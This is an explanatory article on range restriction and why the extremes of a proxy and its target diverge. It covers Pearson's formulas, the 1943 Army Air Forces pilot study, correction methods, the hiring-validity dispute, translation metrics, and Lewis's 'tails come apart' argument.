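# Range restriction and why the tails come apart when a proxy is optimized

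## Why does a proxy correlate less with its target among the cases it selected?

Range restriction occurs when people select cases by a score. The selected cases vary less on that score than the full population does, so within the selected group the score usually correlates less with other things, including the quality the selectors wanted. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other mental traits, have worked with this effect since the early twentieth century, mostly in hiring and admissions. It also bears on the more general worry that anyone who selects hard on an imperfect measure of what they want will end up with something else.

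For example, a firm might give 1,000 applicants a written test and hire the 100 with the highest scores. The test score is the proxy, the measure the firm uses to select people. The target is good work, which the firm can observe only in the people it hires. A year later, the firm compares the test scores with supervisors' ratings and finds hardly any relation among the 100 employees. The test may still have been useful for choosing among the 1,000 applicants.

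Suppose the firm had hired all 1,000, and that test scores and work ratings both average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far cases typically lie from the average; in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of it. The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) that the line accounts for. The regression slope is the expected change in the target per unit increase in the proxy. If r is 0.5 here, each extra test point goes with an extra half rating point on average, and the line accounts for a quarter of the variance in ratings. The other three quarters is scatter around the line, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 rating points.

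### What selection changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose the firm hires on the test alone, so that at any given score it takes either everybody or nobody. The people who scored 70 then have the same average rating, and the same scatter of ratings, as they would if the firm had hired the whole pool. If the average ratings at each score lie on a straight line, and the scatter is equally wide at every score, the hired group follows the same line as the whole pool, with the same scatter around it, but its test scores are less spread out.

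The formula follows directly. Measure proxy and target in units of their standard deviations in the full population, so that the slope equals r. The variance of the target is then 1, of which r² comes from the line and 1 − r² is scatter. Selection multiplies the proxy's standard deviation by some number k, the restriction ratio. The line's part of the variance becomes r²k², while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The squared correlation in the selected group is the line's part divided by the new total, and its square root is

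r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

When k = 1, this gives r. As k approaches zero, so does the correlation, unless r was exactly 1 and there was no scatter.

In the firm's case, if the scores follow a normal distribution, hiring the top tenth cuts their standard deviation from 10 points to about 4.1. A difference of one standard deviation in score used to go with 5 rating points. Among the employees it goes with about 2, against the same 8.7 points of scatter, and the correlation drops to 0.23. For other cuts, still with r = 0.5 and with the averages in standard deviations from the population mean:

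| Group kept | k | r' | Average proxy | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Middle tenth | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The average target is half the average proxy at every cutoff, because the slope is still 0.5. If a firm tightens its standard from the best tenth to the best hundredth, the correlation among its employees will fall from 0.23 to 0.18, but their average quality will rise by almost half a standard deviation.

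The lowest correlation in the table is for the middle tenth of applicants, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles, so the fall is not peculiar to extreme scores. Their scores all lie within about 1.3 points of the average, which leaves the test almost nothing to distinguish them by. The top hundredth is a smaller group, but its scores vary a good deal more because the tail of a normal distribution is stretched out.

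Selection can even raise the correlation. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which only cases more than half a standard deviation from the mean, on either side, are kept. The proxy's standard deviation is then about 1.26 times its population value. For a starting correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.59 after selection, and the slope is again unchanged.

The same chapter applies the restriction to real scores from 668 people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The two correlate at .66. Among people with SAT scores above 1200, the correlation is .43 and the restriction ratio is .51. Putting .66 and .51 into the formula gives .41, which is close to the observed .43 even though the scores weren't generated to satisfy the formula's conditions.

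Those conditions can fail. If extra points stop mattering above some score, the slope is flatter among the top scorers than in the whole pool, and the correlation drops partly because the test is less useful there. The algebra accounts only for the part of the drop caused by the narrower range.

### From crabs' shells to a general result

The English statistician Karl Pearson published the formulas in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection affects the variability and correlation of organs. In his setting, selection happened through death or failure to breed. Some students of heredity had hoped that the correlation between two organs, such as two measurements on a crab, would be the same in every local race of a species and could therefore identify the species. Pearson argued that if selection had formed those races, their correlations must in general differ. He assumed normal distributions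 and covered selection on one character or several at once.

The derivation above used a normal distribution only to find k for a given cut. The formulas need the two conditions used above, a straight line and equal scatter, and D. N. Lawley proved in 1943 that these are enough for any number of variables. In a 1909 footnote quoted in Aitken's *A further note on multivariate selection* (1936), Pearson similarly called his formulas "true far beyond the range of the Gaussian distribution" (another name for the normal distribution). Aitken went further and offered a proof that they hold for any population, but this claim is too broad. If the target is the square of a proxy that is symmetric around zero, their correlation in the population is zero, so the formula gives zero for every selected group. Yet among the cases with positive scores, the target rises with the proxy.

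### The pilots of 1943

Checking this on people requires admitting candidates whom the test would have rejected, and organizations seldom agree to that. The US Army Air Forces did so once. From January 1942 they screened aircrew applicants in two steps. A written qualifying examination rejected between a quarter and a half of them, depending on the pass mark at the time. Those who passed took a battery of written and apparatus tests, which psychologists combined into a "stanine", a score from 1 to 9 for each type of aircrew training. From December 1942 a low stanine could also disqualify a man, so the psychologists had training records only for men whom their tests had approved.

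In *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947), Robert Thorndike, one of the program's psychologists, described the remedy. The program already had Pearson's formulas for estimating what the correlations would have been without selection. Thorndike also wanted actual results, partly because laymen find them more convincing than calculations and the formulas' assumptions needed checking. No one had fully worked out the mathematics for several screenings in a row, either.

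Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, recalled that some regular officers thought it unwise to study procedures that seemed to be working, since the study might find serious defects. Others thought that such research belonged in peacetime. The Army Air Forces approved the plan anyway, on 21 June 1943.

About 40 examining boards around the country each received a quota. Between August and October they offered to let applicants skip the college course that normally came before flying school. The boards accepted volunteers who passed the physical examination, regardless of their scores on the qualifying examination. The recruits also took the whole battery of tests, but their service records carried no stanines. The schools mixed them with the ordinary cadets, and instructors had no way of knowing their scores.

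The boards recruited 1,311 men. Of the 1,270 whose examination scores are known, 41.9% fell below the pass mark. Some recruits never began pilot training, often for physical or administrative reasons. These losses could have biased the sample if they had depended on ability, but Flanagan found that the 1,143 who did begin had practically the same average test scores as everyone tested. Only a fifth of all the recruits graduated from pilot training. The examination did predict graduation, since about 9% of the men who failed it graduated, compared with 28% of those who passed.

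Thorndike could now compute each test's validity, meaning its correlation with success in training, twice: once for the complete group and once for only the men who had passed the qualifying examination. Since training ends in a pass or a failure, he used the biserial correlation. It treats the two outcomes as the two sides of a cut through a continuous, normally distributed skill, and estimates the correlation with that skill. The outcome here was success in the first two stages of training, preflight and primary. A selection from his results:

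| Test | Validity, whole group | Validity, men who passed the examination | Correlation with the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Information | .46 | .35 | .63 |
| Dial and Table Reading | .36 | .29 | .51 |
| Mathematics B | .27 | .19 | .45 |
| Discrimination Reaction Time | .40 | .37 | .40 |
| Two-Hand Coordination | .34 | .28 | .36 |
| Rudder Control | .40 | .40 | .22 |

General Information, a written test, lost almost a quarter of its validity, while Rudder Control, an apparatus test, lost none. Thorndike observed that the tests most similar to the qualifying examination generally lost the most, with some exceptions that he attributed to sampling. Differences of two or three hundredths between tests mean little with groups of this size, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is much larger. Flanagan put the average loss across the tests at about .05.

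The more closely a test correlates with the examination, the more selection on the examination narrows the spread of that test's scores. This is called indirect selection, whereas the firm in the earlier example selected directly on the test whose correlation it then computed. Keeping the top 58% on a normally distributed examination reduces the spread of examination scores to about 0.64 of its original value. The spread of General Information scores then shrinks by roughly an eighth, and that of Rudder Control scores by between one and two percent.

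The narrower spread explains only part of the drop, because reducing the spread by an eighth would lower General Information's correlation only from .46 to about .41. Indirect selection, unlike direct selection, also changes the slope. A man who knew little of what General Information covered but still passed the qualifying examination must have made up the points elsewhere, perhaps on its questions about mechanics, and understanding mechanics also helped men get through flying school. The low scorers on General Information who passed the examination were therefore better prospects than low scorers in general, which narrowed the gap in flying success between low and high scorers. A man's Rudder Control score had hardly any bearing on whether he passed the examination, so low scorers on that test had little to make up for.

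The pass mark in this comparison was lenient. A companion Army Air Forces volume on research methods applied the much stricter standard in force at the end of the war, which required a man to pass the examination and reach a pilot stanine of 7. Only 136 of 1,036 men met it. Among them, the validity of General Information was .20, and that of Mechanical Principles fell from .44 to .03. The validity of the pilot stanine, the program's best single predictor, fell from .64 to .18. The formula for direct selection gives around .3 for a cut that severe. With only 136 men, chance could easily account for the difference between .18 and .3, and the volume warns against relying on the exact values.

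Among those 136 men alone, the pilot stanine would have seemed to predict poorly who could learn to fly. In the complete group, none of the 150 men with a stanine of 1 qualified as pilots, and only 16 of the 291 with a 2 or 3 did. Of the 98 men who scored 8 or 9, including the program's credit for earlier flying experience, only 15 dropped out because they flew badly, were afraid, or asked to leave.

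## What does a weak correlation in a selected group show, and can it be corrected?

A weak correlation among selected cases shows very little on its own. A firm that finds a correlation of 0.23 among its employees may have a fairly good test that it used to select strictly, or a poor test that it barely used. A firm that kept its applicants' scores can tell which by calculating the restriction ratio.

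Robert Thorndike, who had worked on the Army Air Forces experiment, set out three corrections in a 1949 textbook, all based on Pearson's formulas. Researchers mostly use the one known as Case 2, which is for selection on the test itself:

R = (r'/k) / √(1 − r'² + r'²/k²)

This is the earlier formula for range restriction, solved for the full-population correlation R, with r' and k as before. For the firm that hired its top tenth, r' is 0.231 and k is 0.411. The numerator is 0.562 and the square root is 1.124, so R is 0.50, the correlation in the whole pool.

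The correction magnifies chance errors along with the correlation. With 100 employees, a 95% interval around 0.231 runs from about 0.04 to 0.41, and correcting both ends gives 0.09 to 0.74. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) points out that a corrected correlation is less biased but has a larger standard error.

Thorndike's Case 1 also covers direct selection, but it is for researchers who know the change in spread only for the variable not used for selection. Case 3 is for indirect selection. It needs the correlations among the hiring test, the new test and the outcome in the hired group, plus the restriction ratio of the hiring test. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the new test correlates .30 with performance and .50 with the hiring test among those hired, and the hiring test correlates .30 with performance. If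 hiring halved the standard deviation of the hiring test, the new test's correlation with performance among all applicants is .50.

Lawley's formula handles selection on any number of variables. It uses two tables of variances and covariances (a covariance is a correlation before division by the two standard deviations). One table covers the selection variables in the full population, and the other covers every variable in the selected group. The formula returns the complete table for the full population, including outcomes that researchers observed only among the selected. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, recommend it wherever the data allow. They cite a 1994 check by Held and Foley, who cut a group down in steps to a tenth of its size. At every step, the corrected validities were closer to the whole group's validities than the uncorrected ones were.

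All these corrections assume a straight regression line with equal scatter around it. Case 3 and Lawley's formula also require researchers to know what the selection was based on and how widely it varied in the full population, which they often don't. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, observe that employers rely on recommendation letters and personal judgements that nobody turns into numbers, and that people also select themselves. Researchers then tend to use Case 2 instead, which usually corrects too little when selection was indirect.

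### Two tests of the corrections

Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tried Case 2 on data that broke its assumptions. They used the scores of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets, each with an outcome and two tests that correlated at about .60 with each other. In every set the regression line was curved, the scatter was uneven, or both. They then kept between 20% and 90% of the children, using five rules that ranged from selection on the first test alone to selection on the second alone. Each time, they used Case 2 to estimate the first test's correlation with the outcome among all 913.

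When selection depended partly on the second test, the corrected estimates were within 14% of the true value if 90% of the children remained and within 21% if 80% remained. If 70% remained, some were off by as much as 37%. Even so, in five of the six data sets the corrected estimates were consistently closer to the true value than the uncorrected ones.

In the other data set, the outcome rose more steeply and scattered less at high scores. The Case 2 correction is exact if the slope divided by the scatter is the same among the selected as in the population. Here that ratio was much higher among the selected, so the correction greatly overestimated the population correlation, and the uncorrected correlation was nearly always the better estimate. A researcher who sees only the selected group cannot be sure which kind of data set it came from.

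Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, tested the formulas on people who had selected themselves. In 1947, researchers gave a mental test to almost every child in Scotland born in 1936. They followed 1,208 of them, chosen by birthday, into adulthood. When researchers traced the survivors at about age 77, 171 completed a new assessment. For those 171 people, Johnson and colleagues computed correlations between measurements taken in youth, so ageing could affect who took part but not the measurements. They then applied the corrections and compared the results with the correlations in the original sample.

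These are the correlations of two childhood mental tests with teachers' ratings of the children:

| Test and rating | Original sample | The 171 | Corrected for direct selection | Corrected for indirect selection | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moray House, originality | .38 | .32 | .42 | .54 | .41 |
| Moray House, self-confidence | .25 | .15 | .20 | .27 | .25 |
| Terman-Merrill, originality | .43 | .29 | .29 | .37 | .43 |
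| Terman-Merrill, self-confidence | .27 | .14 | .15 | .19 | .25 |

The direct correction, Case 2, barely changed the correlations for the Terman-Merrill test, although they had fallen by a third or more. The participants averaged 13 points more than the original sample on this test, but their scores were nearly as spread out, with a standard deviation of 19.7 against 20.1. Case 2 adjusts a correlation using k, the ratio of these standard deviations, so it has little effect when k is close to 1. Maximum likelihood, which searches for the population values that make the observed data most probable, came closest overall.

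The correction for indirect selection in this comparison also removes the effect of measurement error, which is still present in the original correlations. That explains part of the overshoot on the Moray House test. Chance also matters, since correlations of this size typically vary by about .07 in groups of 171.

To see how common such errors are, Johnson and colleagues used data from 436 adults who had taken 42 mental tests for a study of twins raised apart. They drew two subsamples that imitated the Scottish pattern of participation. They found that 68% of the full corrections for direct selection were off by more than 10%, and 47% were off by more than 20%. For indirect selection, the figures were 90% and 72%.

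These percentages probably make the formulas look worse than they are. The simulated selection hardly changed the spread of scores, so the average direct correction was below 2%, and much of the remaining error must be sampling noise. Many of the true correlations were also close to zero, so an error of .02 can exceed 20% of the true value. The Terman-Merrill result is more worrying, because selection did occur there but was barely detectable from the standard deviation.

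### When selection reverses a correlation

If two independent traits are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their sum exceeds 2 in about 8% of cases. Among those cases, the traits correlate at about −0.73, because a case that is low on one trait must be very high on the other to be included.

The correlation can be calculated from the sum and the difference of the two traits. These are independent, and each has a variance of 2 before selection. Selection cuts the variance of the sum to about 0.314 and leaves the variance of the difference at 2. Subtracting the second variance from the first and dividing by 4 gives the covariance of the traits, −0.422. Adding the two variances and dividing by 4 gives the variance of each trait, 0.579. The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, or −0.73.

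Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can seem related among patients because either can lead to admission.

Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated a milder cut that kept the top half on the sum of two scores. Among those kept, independent scores correlated at −.47, and scores that had correlated at .50 fell to .05. The Case 2 correction raised that .05 only to .07, whereas a correction based on the sum restored it to .50. The article also reports on 1,787 students who had passed the entrance examination for Belgian medical and dental schools. Their science and cognitive test scores correlated at only .13. Both tests counted towards the total that decided admission, and correcting for selection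 on that total raised the correlation to .46.

This kind of selection can make a useful test look harmful. Suppose a firm hires the top 8% of applicants by the sum of their test and interview scores. The two scores are independent and correlate with job performance at 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. Among the people hired, the test correlates with performance at about −0.13, because those with low test scores needed outstanding interviews to be hired, and interviews predict performance better than the test does. The Case 2 correction makes the error worse, giving about −0.17. Case 3, with the combined score as the selection variable, recovers the original 0.3.

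### The dispute over hiring tests

A disagreement about these corrections has changed the ranking of hiring methods in personnel psychology. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 summary of the field gave tests of general cognitive ability a validity of .51. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens argued in 2022 that this figure and many others were too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the argument for practitioners.

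In a predictive study, applicants take a test and researchers later compare their scores with their job performance. In a concurrent study, people who already have the job take the test. Usually only predictive studies report the spread of applicants' scores. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, therefore took an average restriction ratio from predictive studies and applied it to all the studies. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and employers had almost never used the test in question to hire the people in them.

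The restriction in concurrent studies is therefore indirect, and often slight. If the new test correlates at 0.5 with whatever the employer used, and the employer hired the top tenth of applicants, the new test's standard deviation among those hired is about 89% of what it was among all applicants. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 77%. Sackett and colleagues do not dispute the correction formulas, but they made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating the restriction.

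| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |

Newer data account for some of these changes and for a further drop in the figure for cognitive tests, to .23. That figure comes from a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century by Griebe and colleagues, who suggest that work has changed, with less manufacturing and more teamwork.

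The revision matters to anyone designing a hiring procedure because it shrinks the estimated loss in validity from dropping the cognitive test. Removing the test from a combination of six methods lowers the combination's validity from .61 to .56 with the newer estimates, compared with a drop from .66 to .46 with the older ones.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions under which range restriction in concurrent studies is substantial. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, for instance if the test correlates above .70 with the basis for hiring and employers hire at most a tenth of applicants, but they find it implausible that the average study was like that.

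Ones and Viswesvaran objected that cognitive tests show similar observed validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which suggests similar restriction. Sackett's group conceded in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that some of its terminology was loose, but maintained that restriction is less likely to be sizable in concurrent studies and is often negligible there. Similar validities are weak evidence of similar restriction, because applicants and employees may also differ in how hard they try on a test, which could hide a difference in restriction.

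Much of this depends on the value of k. The correlation of .31 for cognitive tests is not corrected for range restriction. As a rough guide, Case 2 would raise it to .34 if k were 0.9 and to .42 if k were 0.7. Leaving it uncorrected assumes that k is exactly 1, which probably makes the estimate too low. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) argues that such caution biases comparisons between hiring methods, and recommends correcting all of them and checking how far the results depend on the assumptions. The dispute is still open, since Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran also joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues in writing *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

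### Translation metrics among the best systems

Developers of machine translation use automatic metrics as a proxy for human ratings. One of the oldest, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a machine's translation shares with a human one. In 2019 the organizers of the field's main annual competition compared metrics with human ratings within progressively smaller groups of the best systems. For 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the groups shrank, and among the top four systems it was near zero or negative. The metrics seemed to have stopped working for good systems.

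In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn kept the number of translation systems fixed and moved a window from the worst systems to the best. With four systems at a time, the correlations varied widely at every quality level and showed no consistent trend with quality. For German to English, BLEU had an almost perfect positive correlation with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but an almost perfect negative one for the top four.

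Range restriction and the small sample both affect the correlation here, apart from any fault in the metrics. If a metric correlates at 0.9 with human ratings across all systems, and the ratings of the best systems have only 0.3 times the full spread, the formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of about 0.53 among those systems. Four systems are also far too few to estimate the correlation. If two normally distributed scores were unrelated, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely in a sample of four.

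The slope is a better check than the correlation for whether the metric fails among the top systems. Because the organizers picked those systems by human rating, the slope to use is the change in metric score per point of human rating. If it is as steep among the top systems as among all of them, the metric still works, and the correlation is weak only because the systems are close together. If it is flatter, the metric is less sensitive to improvements among the top systems.

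*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas, Rei and Martins, 2024) reports signs of both range restriction and a weakness in the metrics. The metrics were least sensitive to differences between translations of the same sentence when quality was high and the translations differed little, as expected under range restriction. But the metrics also often overestimated or underestimated quality when tested on whether they could identify translations in which human annotators had found no errors. A narrow range of quality does not by itself push scores up or down, so this second result points to a weakness in the metrics.

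## Why is the case with the highest proxy score seldom the best one?

Suppose the firm that tests 1,000 applicants has only one vacancy and gives it to the top scorer. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with work quality, the chance that this person is the best worker in the pool is about 4.5%.

In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis (2014) claimed that even when two quantities correlate well, the case with the most extreme value of one seldom has the most extreme value of the other. The tails are the extreme ends of a distribution. Lewis published the post in August 2014 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, under the name Thrasymachus.

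The average NBA player is 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. Lewis estimated that the very highest earners are 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and much further above it in wealth. He admitted in a footnote that standard deviations may be misleading here because income isn't normally distributed. He found his scatter plots through a web search, and a reader noticed that in one of them the person with the strongest arm ranked only fifth or sixth for grip.

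One explanation is that a helpful trait can become harmful in excess. Very tall men may be less agile, a tennis player who works mostly on the serve may neglect other strokes, and extreme intelligence might bring a higher risk of mental illness. Lewis guessed that such trade-offs are common, but he thought it would be odd if every example had one. The tallest people aren't the heaviest, either, and the smartest parents don't have the smartest children. His own explanation needs no trade-off, so finding that the tallest man isn't the best basketball player is little evidence that height ever becomes a handicap. Better evidence would be a fall in average ability among the very tallest men.

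### The ellipse and the larger pool

Lewis first argues from a scatter plot of two normally distributed quantities, on which lines of equal density are ellipses. Suppose both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and one ellipse extends to 4 on the proxy axis. At its rightmost point, the target is 4 times the correlation r, which is 2 if r is 0.5. At its highest point, the target is 4, but the proxy is only 2 for the same r. The two points meet only if r is 1 and the ellipse collapses into a line.

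A commenter called candide iii objected that drawing the ellipse only restates the pattern without explaining it. This seems right, since the cloud of points gets its width from other factors that affect the outcome. Lewis's second argument is about those factors.

In a hypothetical example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If 10 people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are at 3. The 10 are richer on average. But both groups have average conscientiousness, and the chance that at least one of the 10 is 2 or more standard deviations above the mean in it is only about one in five. About 11 of the 500 are. Their two scores add up to at least 5, so they are richer than someone with 4 for intelligence and 0 for conscientiousness. The richest of the 10 has an expected total of about 5.5,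 compared with 6.0 for the richest of the 500, and the richest person across both groups comes from the larger one about three times in four.

One reader made the same point by comparing two basketball teams. The first has the best ten players from the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34, and the second has the best ten from the next 100,000 tallest. The reader estimated that the teams would be about equally good. The first pool is about four inches taller on average, but the second is a hundred times larger.

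Lewis also gave a geometrical argument, which contains an error. If two sets of scores, measured from their averages, are treated as vectors, the cosine of the angle between them is r. Lewis wrote that it is r squared, and concluded that when r squared is 0.5, a case at +4 on the predictor has an expected outcome of +2. The expected outcome is actually about +2.8, because r is about 0.71. It would be +2 if r were 0.5, in which case the predictor would account for a quarter of the variance.

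His own model of wealth confirms this. Intelligence accounts for half the variance there, and a person at +4 in intelligence has an expected total of 4. The total has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so this person's expected wealth is 2.8 standard deviations above average. About one person in 44 is above +2, but only one in 430 is above +2.8.

### Is this just range restriction?

Another reader objected that nothing is special about the tails. If you cover the left nine tenths of a scatter plot, the remaining points look much less like a line, and the same thing happens if you cover everything except a narrow strip in the middle. Lewis replied that a range-restriction story "can become basically isomorphic to my post", but that his version might better explain why the divergence becomes more likely with more observations.

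The reader was right about correlations, as in the earlier example of the middle tenth of applicants. The correlation among the top tenth is about the same whether 100 or 100,000 people apply. But the top scorer is much less likely to be the best of 100,000 than the best of 100, so Lewis was right that sample size matters to who comes first.

Range restriction helps explain this, because the leading scores move closer together as the sample grows. The highest of 10 normally distributed scores exceeds the second highest by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With 100 scores the gap is 0.36, and with a million it is about 0.2. The scatter around the regression line does not shrink, so the top scorer's smaller lead is weaker evidence that it is the best case.

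Still, "isomorphic" is too strong. If the firm replaced every test score with its exponential, the correlation and the restriction ratio would change, but the order of the applicants would not. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015) point out in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes* that the chance that one case comes first on both quantities depends only on how the two rankings are related.

### The probability of a shared maximum

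Dombry and colleagues were interested in questions such as whether the wettest day at one weather station is also the wettest at another. For n independent cases and any continuous distribution, the probability that the same case has the highest proxy (U) and the highest target (V) is

P = n × E[F(U, V)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here F(U, V) is the share of the population below a given case on both quantities. For that case to rank highest on both, the other n − 1 cases must all be below it on both, which has probability F(U, V)ⁿ⁻¹. E is the average over the population, and we multiply by n because any of the n cases could be the one that ranks highest.

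With two cases, the same one wins twice if the difference in proxy and the difference in target have the same sign. For normal variables, the probability of that is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At r = 0.5 this is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for unrelated variables. Larger samples need numerical calculation. These are approximate values for r = 0.5, with the target in standard deviations from the mean:

| Number of cases | Chance that one case is highest on both | Chance if unrelated | Average target of the top scorer |
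|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 11% | 1% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 0.0001% | 2.43 |

For two normal variables with a correlation below 1, the chance that the same case has the highest value on both tends to zero as the sample grows. This follows from a property called asymptotic independence, which Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960. *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) states this property as a limit in which, among cases above a threshold on one variable, the share also above it on the other tends to zero as the threshold rises.

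A proxy is still useful at the extremes. At r = 0.5, about 18% of the cases above +2 on the proxy are also above +2 on the target, which is about 8 times the 2.3% in the whole population. At +3 the share is 6%, about 45 times the population's 0.13%, and at +4 it is 1.5%, nearly 500 times the population's 0.003%.

A commenter on Lewis's post wrote that the chance of a shared maximum decreases to 1/n, the value for unrelated variables. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page about extremes of the normal distribution, gives the same limit. Both the chance and 1/n go to zero, but research on extreme values implies that the chance falls more slowly than 1/n.

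The highest of n cases is roughly in the top 1/n of the population. The rate therefore depends on how often a case in the top 1/n on one variable is also in the top 1/n on the other. According to Fung and Seneta (2015), in *Tail dependence convergence rate for the bivariate skew normal under the equal-skewness condition*, for normal variables this share behaves like

n^(−(1 − r)/(1 + r))

apart from a factor that changes only with the logarithm of n. If r is 0, this is 1/n. If r is 0.5, it is n^(−1/3), so a sample a thousand times larger cuts the chance about tenfold, or slightly more with the logarithmic factor. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) quotes a theorem by Alexander Gnedin that leads to the same rate.

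The web page's own simulations agree with the slower rate. At r = 0.25, the chance of a shared maximum was 0.179 with 10 cases and 0.111 with 20. A fall in proportion to 1/n would have halved it to about 0.09, whereas Fung and Seneta's rate, including the logarithmic factor, gives 0.112. The page also approximates the normal distribution with a different joint distribution, for which it gives an exact formula. Under that distribution, the chance falls in proportion to 1/n and is only 0.077 with 20 cases.

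The page is right that it is only weak evidence against a proxy when the highest-scoring case isn't the best one. In its simulations, the highest-scoring case has an even chance of being the best only when the correlation reaches about 0.78 with 10 cases or 0.91 with 100, and few proxies for anything complicated correlate that strongly.

### When the tails stay together

One commenter tried a predictor drawn from the Cauchy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, and added normal noise to produce the outcome. The cases with the most extreme predictor values then matched those with the most extreme outcomes very well. The commenter suspected that, as the sample grew, the chance of the same case having the highest value on both would approach 1.

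When 1,000 true values are drawn from a standard Cauchy distribution and the proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same case ranks first on both more than 99% of the time. The largest value is typically about 460 and the second largest about 190, a gap that the noise can hardly ever close. When Lewis ran the commenter's code and plotted the results, he got virtually a straight line.

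But heavy tails alone don't make the case with the highest proxy score more likely to be the best one. Whether the same case comes first on both measures depends only on the rankings, so stretching a normal proxy and a normal target into Cauchy distributions without changing the order of the cases would leave a shared maximum exactly as rare. In the commenter's example, the highest values of the predictor and the outcome tend to occur together because the largest predictor values far outweigh everything else that affects the outcome.

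Another reader mentioned financial markets, where sectors that are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times crash together. Statisticians call this tail dependence. It also occurs in the joint Student's t distribution, which is heavy-tailed and in which the share of cases that are extreme on both variables levels off above zero.

### Choosing the top scorer anyway

Lewis was writing partly for effective altruists, who try to find the charities and careers that do the most good. Even if their assessments are very accurate, the charity they rank first out of many is unlikely to be the best. But they don't know which of the others is better, so Lewis concluded the top-ranked charity is still the best bet. He thought the problem should mainly make people less confident.

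The table supports him. As the number of applicants rises from 10 to 1,000, the top scorer's chance of being the best falls from 30% to 4.5%, but their expected quality more than doubles. No other applicant has a higher expected quality or a better chance of being the best. The top scorer's quality will still usually fall short of their score, an effect known as regressional Goodhart.

For normal variables, the top scorer's percentile on the outcome improves as the sample grows. At r = 0.5, the chance that the top scorer is in the best tenth of the population on the outcome is about 49% with 100 cases, 65% with 1,000 and 91% with a million. Lewis was too pessimistic in thinking, from his simulations, that the percentile stays about the same.

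He also wondered whether donors should spread their money over several charities sooner than they otherwise would, but the statistics alone don't give them a reason to. A donor who wants the greatest expected benefit should fund the top-ranked charity until diminishing returns bring it level with the second. The case for investigating several leading candidates further before choosing is stronger, since their scores are close together and the best option may well be among them.

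### Happiness and morality

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, extended the idea to concepts. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotion, and African countries rank highest on how meaningful people find their lives. Alexander suggests that people learn the word "happiness" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't determine which of several correlated things the word refers to. Two people could therefore agree about how happy almost everyone is and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

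The country rankings are an ordinary example of Lewis's pattern, since the measured scores behind them correlate imperfectly. The extension to concepts is only an analogy, because people who disagree about what happiness means haven't drawn a sample from a joint distribution, and there may be no agreed scale for measuring their different notions of it.

Alexander next applies the analogy to morality, where it is weaker still. Moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but they recommend very different things when taken to extremes. In Lewis's normal model, the same regression line holds everywhere, so a case that is extreme on one quantity still does well, on average, on the other, as people with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms. But a utilitarian might favour a universe full of nervous tissue in a state of euphoria, which would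 be abominable from a religious point of view.

Alexander doubted that the tails metaphor still fit moral systems, which he compared to train lines that share a track and then split. His comparison describes people extending a rule from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. The correlation among the familiar cases cannot show whether the systems will diverge in the unfamiliar ones.

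## Does selecting harder on a proxy ever stop improving the target?

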